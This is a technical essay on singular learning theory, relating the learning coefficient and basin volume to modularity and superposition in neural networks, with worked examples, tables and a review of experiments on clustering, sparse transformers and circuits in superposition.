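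This guarantee applies only in the limit ε → 0. At a finite resolution, a constraint can reduce the volume and still lower the slope λ(ε). For example, adding 10⁴w⁴ to the loss w² shortens the low-loss interval at every ε. But when ε is well above 10⁻⁴, the quartic term dominates and the slope is close to 1/4 instead of 1/2.

With the connecting weights fixed, the effective parameter count of the whole network is at most twice the sum of the coefficients of L_C and L₂, where L₂ is the loss for M₂ with M₁ left unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues state that the two are equal, which is not always true. The bound holds because a small change in the shared variables changes M₂'s outputs by at most a proportional amount, so the network's loss is at most a constant multiple of L_C + L₂. Lin shows that if one loss is at most a constant multiple of another, its coefficient is no higher.

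The two-weight example reaches the bound when a = b = 0. The constraint on a adds 1 to the count, b adds nothing because it is free while a is zero, and the total of 1 is correct. When a = b = 1, the output is x. The constrained loss then contains (a − 1)² and the loss for M₂ contains (b − 1)², which gives a count of 2. But the actual loss is proportional to (ab − 1)², which stays at zero if a doubles while b halves, so the true count is 1. Connecting the modules lets their weights change together without changing the loss, and the constrained loss excludes this freedom by construction. An upper bound on the coupled network's count therefore does not show that coupling raises the count.

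### The cost of a weak connection

Connections in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so Bushnaq and colleagues estimate how much freedom a connection of weight w removes at resolution ε.

Suppose that moving along a free direction in M₁ changes the shared variable by a typical amount δ. The signal that reaches M₂ then changes by wδ, and the loss rises by roughly w²δ². For the rise to stay below ε, δ² must stay below roughly ε/w². A connection of strength w therefore restricts M₁ as much as a connection of strength 1 would at the coarser resolution ε/w². If we write w as ε^k, this resolution is ε^(1−2k).

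Let γ̃ be the number of degrees of freedom that a connection of strength 1 removes. Removing γ̃ degrees of freedom multiplies the low-loss volume by about ε^(γ̃/2). At the coarser resolution, the factor is ε^((1−2k)γ̃/2), which corresponds to removing (1 − 2k)γ̃ degrees of freedom. Since k = log w / log ε, the cost of the connection is

γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) γ̃

for strengths between √ε and 1. Below √ε the connection makes no noticeable difference to the loss, and the cost is zero.

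At ε = 10⁻⁴, a link of strength 0.1 has log w / log ε = 1/4 and carries a penalty of half of γ̃, so two such links carry the same penalty as one link of strength 1. With γ̃ = 1, the strong link cuts the range over which the shared variable can move to a hundredth, while a weak link cuts it to a tenth. Two weak links acting on two independent variables therefore reduce the volume to a hundredth, as the single strong link does. The volume factors multiply, so the penalties, which are measured on a logarithmic scale, add.

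| Link strength | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The values in the table are fractions of γ̃. Weak links count for more as the amount of data grows and ε gets smaller. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the values for two links of strength 0.1 add up to a third more than the value for one link of strength 1. Two modules that are effectively separate after ten thousand data points may no longer be after a hundred million.

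This rule does not match the effective parameter count defined by Bushnaq and colleagues, which is based on the slope of log V against log ε for a network with fixed weights. For a link of fixed strength 0.1, the allowed range of the shared variable is proportional to √ε at every resolution finer than 0.01, so by their definition the link already contributes the full γ̃ at ε = 10⁻⁴. The derivation gives a partial contribution because it holds k fixed instead of w, which makes the link weaken as ε shrinks. The rule therefore measures the total volume lost at one resolution, not the exponent λ. This is still reasonable to track, since posterior weight depends on volume.

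The rule also assumes that every full-strength link removes the same amount of freedom and that the constraints are independent. If two links of strength 0.1 carry the same variable to different units of M₂, they act like a single link of strength about 0.14. At ε = 10⁻⁴, they then remove 0.58γ̃ of freedom together instead of γ̃. Bushnaq and colleagues call the rule a rough approximation and a starting guess. They suggest using it to find modules by dividing a network to minimize the sum of log(w/√ε) over the links between the parts. *The Local Interaction Basis*, a summary of this work and its sequel, describes this measure of modularity as preliminary.

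### When the connecting weights can vary

All of these results assume that the weights between modules are fixed at their trained values, but a Bayesian learner's posterior ranges over those weights too. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how much the connecting weights add to the effective parameter count, so they do not confidently conclude that better-separated modules lower the count overall.

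When the connecting weights move by a small distance s, the loss is at most a constant times the sum of s² and the loss before the move. By the sum rule, each connecting weight therefore adds at most 1/2 to λ. Letting more weights vary can also reduce λ. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, considers the function x² + y² + z² + w³, for which holding w at zero raises the coefficient from 1 to 3/2. Squaring the function turns it into a non-negative loss and halves both values, so λ is 1/2 when w can vary and 3/4 when it cannot. This loss is zero only at x = y = z = 0 when w is zero, but on a whole sphere when w is slightly negative. A coefficient computed with the connecting weights frozen can therefore be too low or too high.

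A single linear layer is simple enough to settle exactly. Let y = Wx, with d inputs, d outputs and no biases, and let the inputs be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1. For a trained matrix W*, the behavioural loss is

L_B(W) = Σᵢⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W*ᵢⱼ)²

This is a sum of d² squares, so λ = d²/2 for every W*. A diagonal W* splits the layer into d perfectly separate modules with one weight each, while a W* without zeros has no modules. With d = 10, both have an effective parameter count of 100. The loss constrains the zero weights too, as in the two-input copying layer of the previous section. Freezing the 90 off-diagonal weights would reduce the count to 10 for either matrix.

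The low-loss region has the same shape for every W*, so under a uniform prior the entire volume V(ε) is the same, not just λ. Even a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which favours small weights, gives the identity matrix no advantage over a dense rotation matrix, because the squared weights of each sum to d.

Something similar holds for the free directions that come from dependent activations in a nonlinear network. Suppose two modules are each 50 units wide in two adjacent layers, giving 5,000 weights within the modules and 5,000 between them. If each module's activations have rank 40 and the modules compute unrelated things, the first layer has rank 80 out of 100. Each of the 20 dependences gives one free direction for each of the 100 receiving units, for a total of 2,000, half of them among the weights between modules. A densely connected layer of the same size and rank also has 2,000.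 If the two modules' activations overlapped enough to reduce the joint rank to 60, there would be 4,000. Modules that carry independent information therefore have fewer of these free directions than modules that duplicate each other.

### Rank rather than sparsity

In linear networks with more than one layer, the function learned does affect λ, but through its rank. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the exact coefficient for linear networks of any depth. It depends only on the widths of the layers and on the rank r of the overall map from input to output. For two layers in which every width is d, the formula reduces to

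λ = (3d² + 2dr − r²)/8

when d − r is even, with an extra 1/8 when it is odd. At full rank, r = d, this is d²/2 again. The next table gives the effective parameter count for networks of width 10, leaving out biases, which would add 10 to every entry.

| Function from 10 inputs to 10 outputs | Rank | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each output copies a different input | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
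| Dense matrix of full rank | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One output copies one input, the others are zero | 1 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Every output is the sum of all the inputs | 1 | 100 | 80 | 70 |

The first and third functions have the sparsest wiring possible for their rank and the second and fourth have no zeros, yet functions of the same rank have the same count. With two or more layers, the function in the last row, where every input affects every output, has a lower count than the perfectly modular function in the first row. Depth matters because a low-rank map leaves unused dimensions in the hidden layers, and the weights into and out of those dimensions have some freedom to vary. A related effect occurs in some nonlinear models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* reports that λ can fall with depth in polynomial networks with repeated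 weights.

These rows compare different functions, but a two-layer linear network can compute the same function with modular or non-modular wiring. If both weight matrices are the identity, ten separate channels run from input to output. Replacing the first matrix with a dense rotation Q and the second with Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged but makes every hidden unit depend on every input. Multiplying the first matrix by Q and the second by Q⁻¹ is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates that leaves the loss unchanged. Lau and colleagues proved that such changes preserve the local learning coefficient, so the modular and scrambled networks have the same λ. In a ReLU network, rotating the hidden units generally changes the function, so this equivalence does not carry over.

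### What "all else equal" leaves open

These examples don't contradict the argument of Bushnaq and colleagues, who allow that a particular non-modular network may have a lower λ than a particular modular one and claim an advantage for modularity only when all else is equal. All else is equal only if the two networks have the same number of parameters, the same freedom within their modules, and connecting weights that add the same amount to the effective parameter count. Coupling must also not create free directions that run through both modules, as it did when a could double while b halved. The linear layer meets these conditions, but modularity gives it no advantage because its one-weight modules contain no free directions that coupling could remove.

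They say the argument could fail in practice if modularity raises the effective parameter count for some other reason. The rank calculation suggests one, since modules that carry independent information raise the rank of the activations. They add that non-modular solutions may be far more numerous, so that the solution with the lowest loss and the lowest effective parameter count is typically not modular. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would be more degenerate, but free directions shared between modules may be one. A separate difficulty is that circuits that overlap in the same neurons may not divide into modules at all.

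The other failure they mention is that real networks may have no modular solutions with low loss. Whether such solutions exist depends partly on the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu et al., 2025) studies networks with non-negative activations and low energy use. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions on the data for the neurons of an optimal network to separate into modules that each encode a single variable. When the data do not meet these conditions, the optimal network mixes variables within neurons. The result illustrates that a modular solution can be worse than a mixed one at the task it has to perform, although energy use is not the same as the learning coefficient.

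This argument is not enough to compare a modular network with a non-modular one that computes a different function. Each network has zero behavioural loss at its own parameters, however well or badly it fits the data, so having a lower coefficient does not make a network the more likely result of training. Removing a connection also usually changes the function. For example, with a = b = 1, cutting the link between M₁ and M₂ leaves both weights free and lowers the effective parameter count from 1 to 0, but the network then outputs zero instead of x.

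## Experiments on modularity and basin width

Experiments on modularity can address three separate questions: whether trained networks are modular, whether pressure towards modularity widens basins, and whether modular networks generalise better. People often take evidence on one as evidence on another. Whatever the size of its basin, a network can have modules because a researcher added a penalty that pushed the weights between them towards zero. It can also generalise well because its wiring happens to match the task. Most of the experiments therefore don't test the argument from weak coupling, which is about basins.

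### Looking for modules in ordinary networks

*The Local Interaction Basis* follows up the theory of Bushnaq and colleagues by searching for modules in trained networks. Single neurons often take part in several unrelated computations, so the method first describes each layer's activations in new coordinates. It starts with the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest. It then measures how strongly each direction affects the next layer, drops those with no effect, and rotates the remainder to line up with the strongest effects. The two deletions remove the dependent activations and dependent Jacobians described earlier. The rotation is meant to make interactions between adjacent layers sparse, but the paper does not prove that it always gives the sparsest description.

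To test sparsity, they score every interaction between adjacent layers and delete as many of the weakest as they can without performance falling below a set threshold. They then use a clustering algorithm to find modules, with the logarithm of each interaction's strength as input, based on the cost rule in the previous section. The baseline is a description by principal components alone.

The clearest modules appeared in a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on this task typically represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and different frequencies should interact little. The developers trained five transformers from different random starts, and all five reached 100% accuracy. In one, the clusters mostly matched the network's main frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But the developers had picked this network as the simplest of the five and tuned the clustering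 algorithm's resolution for it. The modules in the other four were less clear-cut, and the developers concluded that the clustering did not work reliably.

The sparsity results for modular addition were also mixed. To keep 99.9% accuracy, the new coordinates needed fewer interactions than principal components across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the feed-forward layer in only three. The new variables were not clearly easier to interpret either. A single frequency explained over 90% of the variance in 74 of the 150 most important variables from all five networks, compared with 68 of 150 for principal components. The difference comes entirely from one network. Without it, the counts are 61 of 120 for the new variables and 63 of 120 for principal components.

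The new coordinates gave better results on a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, which sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes with 47 to 48% accuracy. Interactions became sparser in every layer of all five trained copies, and in one copy, keeping only 25 interactions between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, a single direction accounted for almost all of the separation between animals and vehicles. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category (animal or vehicle) raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports the interpretation that it distinguishes the two.

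The method found no modules in two language models, Tinystories-1M and the 85-million-parameter GPT2-small. According to Apollo Research's summary, its interactions were slightly sparser than those between principal components in Tinystories-1M and no sparser in GPT2-small, although the full paper reports a small, noisy gain in some layers of GPT2-small. With either the method's coordinates or principal components, the developers could delete 80 to 95% of GPT2-small's interactions before its loss rose by 0.1, an increase they call relatively large. The remaining interactions were still too dense to interpret. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The developers suspect that this is false for language models, whose features may overlap, so the result is weaker evidence against modules than it would be if the assumption held.

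Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, looked for modules among the neurons themselves. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k clusters and compute

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

C is 1 if no weight connects different clusters, and about 1/k for a random division into k clusters. In a CIFAR-10 classifier with ordinary training, the algorithm's best division into two clusters had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Grouping weights by how similarly they changed during training raised C slightly. Results for the language model Pythia-70M were similar, and Golechha and colleagues call the clusters in ordinary networks highly enmeshed.

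However, C depends on the coordinates. In the two-layer linear network of the previous section, ten separate channels give C = 1 for both weight matrices. Rotating the hidden units lowers C to about 0.5 for two clusters but leaves the function and λ unchanged. A low C therefore does not rule out modules in other coordinates, and it cannot replace measuring λ.

How modular a network looks depends on the measure. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) groups the components of three language models into communities and describes them as tightly knit internally, but also reports extensive interaction between them. None of these three studies reports λ or basin volume alongside its measure of modularity.

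### Pressures that produce modules

Living things are highly modular, but simulated evolution tends to produce non-modular networks. Kashtan and Alon (2005) proposed that changing goals explain the difference. They evolved tiny neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina four pixels wide and two high. When the goal was always to detect patterns on both sides, the networks did not become modular. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", they developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs.

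In 2022 a team that included Lucius Bushnaq tried to reproduce the neural-network experiment and mostly failed. Their networks stayed non-modular under a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies. However, the team had simplified the original selection procedure and did not try a second experiment with logic circuits. They suspected that switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours networks fine-tuned for that one switch, and suggested drawing new goals at random instead.

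Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. Their networks became modular, and after a single change of goal they adapted faster than networks evolved without the penalty. Both experiments concern how modules arise and how quickly networks adapt, and neither measured λ or basin volume.

Brain-inspired modular training applies a connection cost to networks trained by gradient descent. As IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes it, the method gives every neuron a position in space and makes long connections costlier than short ones. In an ordinary network, reordering the neurons within a layer changes nothing, so distance has no meaning until the method adds it. (This freedom to reorder doesn't affect λ, because it produces separate copies of a solution instead of a direction along which the weights can move continuously.)

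Golechha and colleagues rewarded modularity by adding C to the training objective, usually with four clusters fixed in advance. A one-layer transformer trained this way solved modular addition completely, and every component was fully clusterable. So modular solutions with low loss exist for at least this task, a condition that Bushnaq and colleagues had said might not hold. On a set of chemistry problems, however, a clustered version of the language model Gemma did worse than an unclustered one.

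The clusters did not become more specialised than those in ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues tested this by running each network with only one cluster active, and then with only that cluster switched off. In the clustered CIFAR-10 classifier, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but groups of neurons in the unclustered classifier also specialised in particular classes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster could rarely handle an example alone, whether or not the model had been trained for clustering. Clustering did make circuits, the parts of the network needed for one task, smaller in the CIFAR-10 classifier. This need not mean that clusters correspond to subtasks, since removing connections between clusters leaves fewer paths for any circuit to include.

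In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they removed most connections by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. They then found the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections, and its four main components had 41 connections in total to the rest of the network.

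This sparsity reduces capability. At a fixed total number of parameters, sparser models had smaller circuits but higher loss. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed reduced both, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. They consider sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

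They evaluate the models by loss and circuit size, not by λ or basin volume, and circuit size cannot replace λ here. Training holds most weights at zero, so λ computed over only the non-zero weights would omit directions that a dense network's λ includes.

Noise can also produce modules without anyone specifying the clusters. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. During training they added random noise to every hidden activation h, with variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, which gives every unit equally strong noise, the networks mixed the four inputs. With α = 1 or 2, which give more active units more noise, the connections separated into four clusters. A linear network stayed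 dense even with α = 2.

A calculation for a network with one hidden layer explains part of this. The noise raises the expected squared error by

ΔL = σ² Σ W_ij² |h_j|^α

where σ sets the noise strength and W_ij is the weight from hidden unit j to output i. For α = 0 the activations drop out, leaving a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotating the hidden units does not change this sum, so mixing the inputs costs nothing extra, as with the Gaussian prior in the previous section. For larger α the penalty depends on which units are active, and in nonlinear networks this can favour keeping the inputs apart.

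Stronger noise increased modularity but also increased test error in small networks. Qian and colleagues measure modularity by the structure of the connections. Their λ values are eigenvalues of a connection matrix and are unrelated to the learning coefficient.

### Generalisation and the amount of data

The best theoretical case for modular networks is that they can learn modular tasks from less data. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang et al., 2025) shows that, on such tasks, the number of training examples a non-modular network needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the task, while the number a modular network needs does not depend on that dimension. The paper also introduces a learning rule for modular networks that improves generalisation in experiments, including on data unlike the training data.

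The advantage applies to networks whose structure already suits the task. Qian and colleagues found that networks starting from a modular structure generalised well beyond their training data, but that the number of examples needed to discover the modules from scratch grew exponentially with the number of independent parts of the task. A network without built-in modules may therefore still need a large dataset to find them.

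*Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) varies the share of connections that cross between groups of units. With c equal groups, random wiring gives a share of 1 − 1/c, or three quarters for four groups, and any smaller share means some degree of modularity. Modular wiring helped learning as long as enough connections still crossed between groups, so complete separation isn't always best for performance.

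These results concern error rates and data requirements, which do not determine λ. Singular learning theory links a lower λ to better generalisation for a Bayesian learner, but a network can also generalise better because its architecture excludes wrong functions. Better generalisation is therefore not evidence that a modular solution has a wider basin than a non-modular one in the same parameter space.

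### Evidence on basin width

In 2022, Bushnaq's team proposed a direct test of the prediction that modular solutions have broader basins. They would train networks to zero loss on one task, choose solutions that differed in modularity, change the parameters slightly and measure how quickly the loss rose. They reported that their first experiments, with simple networks on the retina task, seemed to support the prediction, and Bushnaq reported informally that connection costs broadened basins. They asked others to replicate the work. No published version with data seems to have followed, so outsiders cannot check the size of the effect or how the team measured it.

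A connection cost can also make a basin look broader without making the network more modular. Suppose a network computes uvx, where the input x has variance 1 and the target is x. The settings u = 4, v = 1/4 and u = v = 1 both fit the target exactly, and λ is 1/2 at both. Small random changes of typical size s in each weight raise the loss by about s²(u² + v²), which is 16s² at the first setting and 2s² at the second. A penalty on weight size favours the second setting, so the solution would appear eight times less sensitive in a perturbation test even though the wiring had not changed. A fair test would need a control group with equally small weights but no extra modularity.

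The cost term also complicates measurements of basin width. Including it in the measured loss can make the basin look narrower, because moving the weights changes the cost. Without it, the trained network may not be at a minimum of the loss, because training balanced accuracy against the cost. The behavioural loss from the first section avoids both problems because it only compares outputs with those of the trained network.

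Qian and colleagues' experiment provides an indirect link between flatness and modules. When α = 2, adding noise to a hidden unit is equivalent to multiplying all its outgoing weights by the same random factor, close to 1. Training with this noise therefore penalises, on average, solutions whose outputs are sensitive to such changes, and it produced modules in their nonlinear networks. But the noise changes the weights along only one direction per hidden unit, or 96 directions in a network with 2,304 weights. It could also widen a basin along these directions by lowering the curvature without changing λ.

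There is also indirect evidence against the idea that modular solutions hold most of the low-loss volume. If they did, and training found solutions in proportion to volume, modules should appear without a special penalty. Golechha and colleagues showed that a fully clusterable network can solve modular addition, yet the ordinary networks they examined were barely more clusterable than chance. Qian and colleagues argue that modular solutions are hard to find because they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of all solutions. In their network, completely separating a layer of 32 units into four equal modules means setting 768 of its 1,024 incoming weights to zero, while a mixed network can scramble the inputs in many ways and unscramble them later. A typical modular solution could still have a wider basin than a typical mixed one, because the mixed solutions could take up more volume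 by being more numerous.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure λ directly against modularity, though the tools to do so exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers already apply the local learning coefficient to trained networks. Scherlis and Belrose designed their volume estimator to compare networks in unrelated parts of parameter space, such as ones that generalise better or worse, and it needs far fewer samples than the usual estimates of λ. A suitable test would compare clustered and ordinary transformers that both solve modular addition. The measurement would have to let the weights between clusters vary and cover several resolutions, because the theory doesn't settle how much those weights add to the effective parameter count.

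## Superposition and distributed computation

The search for modules in GPT2-small assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. This assumption fails under superposition, where a network overlaps features or circuits to store more of them than it has neurons. A single neuron or weight can belong to many circuits, so a network could perform many separate computations without having any separate groups of neurons. This creates two difficulties for the argument from weak coupling. The free directions of different circuits can interact through shared weights, and a network full of circuits may have few free directions left.

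### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in a small network that compresses n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i. Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, networks did the same when features were usually active, but stored more as features became rarer. The extra features first shared dimensions in opposite pairs, then formed other geometric arrangements as features became rarer still.

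Two equally important features can share one dimension with little error if they are rarely active. The network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and recover the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Recovery is perfect if only one feature is active. If both are active, each recovered value is too low by the smaller of the two original values, and the squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. When each feature is independently active with probability p, the expected error from sharing is therefore p²/3. Storing only one feature and always using the average value for the other gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. If both features are always active, the error is 1/3 from sharing and only 1/12 from dropping one. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the error from sharing is about a hundredth of the error from dropping one.

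Elhage and colleagues were unsure which of their results would carry over to real networks. Later theory has focused on how wide a layer must be for its features to remain readable. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reading back every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Sparse optimisation, a slower nonlinear method, can work with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

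### Many circuits in one set of neurons

A network has to compute with its features as well as store them. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that the toy model already computes in a minimal way, since it amounts to a set of one-layer circuits that each copy one feature from input to output. Circuits with several layers are harder to overlap because errors in one layer feed into the next.

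*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes a way to pack T small networks, or circuits, each with n parameters, into one large network. If only k circuits are active on any input, the large network needs about kTn parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of circuits that fit therefore grows with the number of weights rather than the number of neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel doubt that any construction can use fewer parameters than the circuits have in total, because the large network's weights must specify every circuit.

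Their calculation of how errors build up over several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrects it with a modified construction. T circuits, each d neurons wide, share a network D neurons wide, and at most z of them are active at once. Each circuit neuron has copies on S different network neurons, and no two circuit neurons share more than one network neuron. Averaging over the copies recovers the circuit neuron's value. The weight matrix of a layer is a sum over circuits:

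W = Σ_t E_t w_t U_t

Here w_t is the small weight matrix of circuit t, U_t reads the circuit's values out of the large network, and E_t writes the results onto the copies.

In the first layer, active circuits leak into the circuits that share their neurons, with a typical error of √(zd/D) relative to the signal. From the second layer on, the leaked signal also passes through the weights of inactive circuits and returns to the active ones. Those weights are present even when their circuits are inactive, so the error grows with the total number of circuits and is about √((l − 1)zTd²/D²) at layer l. The flat part of the ReLU keeps this error much smaller than it would otherwise be, because it sets neurons that serve only inactive circuits to zero, which blocks most of the noise.

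Keeping even the worst errors small limits the number of circuits to roughly

T_max ≈ D²/(z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. The number of features that a layer can merely store, without computing on them, grows exponentially with D.

For D = 1,000, d = 4 and one active circuit at a time, the formula gives 62,500 circuits, compared with 250 if each circuit had its own neurons. But the formula leaves out constant factors, and at 62,500 circuits the estimated second-layer error is as large as the signal. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the construction at this width with hand-set weights. Each circuit had six layers and rotated a pair of numbers by its own fixed angle if a switch was on. At about 500 circuits, it was already hard to keep noise from overwhelming the computation in the first few layers. In the comments, one of the developers says the method works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004.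 At these widths, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. The developers expect larger networks to have more room for superposition.

Trained networks may not use such sparse wiring. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy model trained to compute logical ANDs of its inputs and finds dense circuits, whereas theoretical constructions usually rely on sparse ones. Linsefors also saw no sparse connections in toy models with a single computational layer until she added noise to the inputs to imitate the errors of earlier layers. She describes these experiments as unfinished.

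### Free directions in shared weights

In the modularity argument of Bushnaq and colleagues, every parameter is either inside one module or on a connection between modules. Parameters cannot be divided this way in the sum for W, because one weight can contain contributions from several circuits. A change to the weights that preserves one circuit's outputs may alter another's.

Suppose a network outputs usx on one kind of input and vsx on another, with u = v = s = 1. Each circuit alone has one free direction, because doubling s and halving its other weight leaves its output unchanged. But doubling s and halving only u would double the second circuit's output. When s doubles, the network keeps its outputs only if u and v both halve. Sharing s therefore leaves the network with one free direction instead of two, even though the circuits are never active on the same input.

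However, sharing does not raise the effective parameter count. Two separate circuits would have four weights and two free directions, for a count of 2. The shared version has three weights and one free direction, which also gives 2.

Something similar holds more generally for the Hessian. If every input activates exactly one circuit, the Hessian of the behavioural loss is a sum of matrices, one for each circuit's inputs, and its rank is at most the sum of their ranks. Sharing weights between circuits therefore does not in itself add constraints. If one circuit constrains 30 combinations of weights and another constrains 20, the network has at most 50 constraints, so a network of 60 weights has at least 10 flat directions.

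This result has two limits. Higher-order terms can still make λ larger than half the rank. Overlap can also increase the number of constraints each circuit imposes, because its signal must not reach the other circuits' outputs.

### When circuits are rarely active together

When two circuits are active on the same input, their signals can interfere, and moving along a free direction in one may change the other's output. This may be only a minor problem for the modularity argument if such interference is rare, because the behavioural loss is an average over inputs.

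Suppose moving a distance δ along a free direction of one circuit changes the other circuit's output by wδ, but only on the fraction q of inputs where both are active. The average loss then rises by qw²δ², the same as if a coupling of strength w√q acted on every input. If two independent circuits are each active on 1% of inputs, q is 0.0001, so interference of strength 1 has an effective strength of 0.01. Under the coupling rule of Bushnaq and colleagues, a link contributes nothing if its strength is at most √ε, so this interference is negligible at ε = 10⁻⁴. At ε = 10⁻⁸, it contributes half as much as a full-strength link.

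| Two circuits with interference of strength 1 | Effective strength | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Cost at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each active on 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Independent, each active on 10% of inputs | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Always active together, on 1% of inputs | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Both active on every input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

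The table gives each link's penalty as a fraction of the penalty for a full-strength link. These fractions approach 1 in every row as ε goes to zero, so rarity helps preserve low-loss volume at a given amount of data but does not lower λ.

A circuit that is rarely active at the same time as any particular circuit may still be active alongside at least one other circuit most of the time. If 100 independent circuits read the same variable, and each is active on 1% of inputs, at least one of them is active on 63% of inputs. The increases in loss add up, so the effective strength rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. At ε = 10⁻⁴, this counts as half a full link instead of zero.

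The reply also covers only collisions between signals. In the example with the shared weight s, moving s and compensating with u alone damages the second circuit on all of its inputs, not just on those where both circuits are active. If that circuit is active 1% of the time, the effective strength is 0.1. In the construction of Linsefors and Bushnaq, the largest errors reach active circuits through inactive ones, so a circuit can cause interference even when inactive.

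### Networks packed near capacity

The second difficulty is that superposition uses dimensions that would otherwise be unused. Suppose a layer of 100 units stores 60 features in separate dimensions. Each of the 40 unused dimensions gives one free direction in parameter space for every unit in the next layer. If the layer instead stores 300 overlapping features that span all 100 dimensions, none of these free directions remain.

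Chen, Lau and colleagues calculated exact learning coefficients for a case of this kind in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Their version of the toy model has 18 parameters and stores six features in two dimensions, with only one feature active at a time. In some solutions, the stored features point to the corners of a regular polygon.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Effective parameter count | Free directions |
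|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth feature ignored | 0.0687 | 7 | 14 | 4 |
| Pentagon, constant guess for the sixth feature | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 17 | 1 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 17 | 1 |

The first pentagon has four free directions. Three are the two weights and the bias for the sixth feature, which can vary within limits, and the fourth is a rotation of the whole figure, which never changes the output. In the hexagon, those three parameters store the sixth feature, and only the rotation remains free. The second pentagon has the same λ as the hexagon although it stores one fewer feature, so the number of stored features does not by itself determine λ.

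The theory predicts that the Bayesian posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points, and Chen and colleagues found the switch between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the posterior. With enough data, the posterior therefore favors the solution with lower loss over the one with more free directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) later used the share of features represented to study the toy model's transition from representing some features to representing all of them.

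The example shows that freeing parameters in one part of a network need not lower the total count. If a more modular design frees three parameters, training may use them to represent another feature, and modularity would then appear as lower loss instead of lower λ. The pentagon and hexagon values do not show that overlapping circuits are less degenerate than separate circuits of equal accuracy, because the two solutions have different losses and six features cannot have separate dimensions in a two-dimensional layer.

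Extra capacity seems to remain useful even when a network already represents every feature. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), the loss of toy models in this condition was roughly inversely proportional to their width, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01 for three distributions of feature frequency.

It is unclear how close real networks are to capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, increased the number of features when the task was easy for the network and reduced it when the task was hard. Networks therefore seem to have had spare capacity on easy tasks.

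In *Rotations in Superposition*, Bushnaq reports early results from decomposing models such as GPT-2 Small. The number of basic circuit pieces rarely seemed to exceed the number of neurons in a layer. He doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

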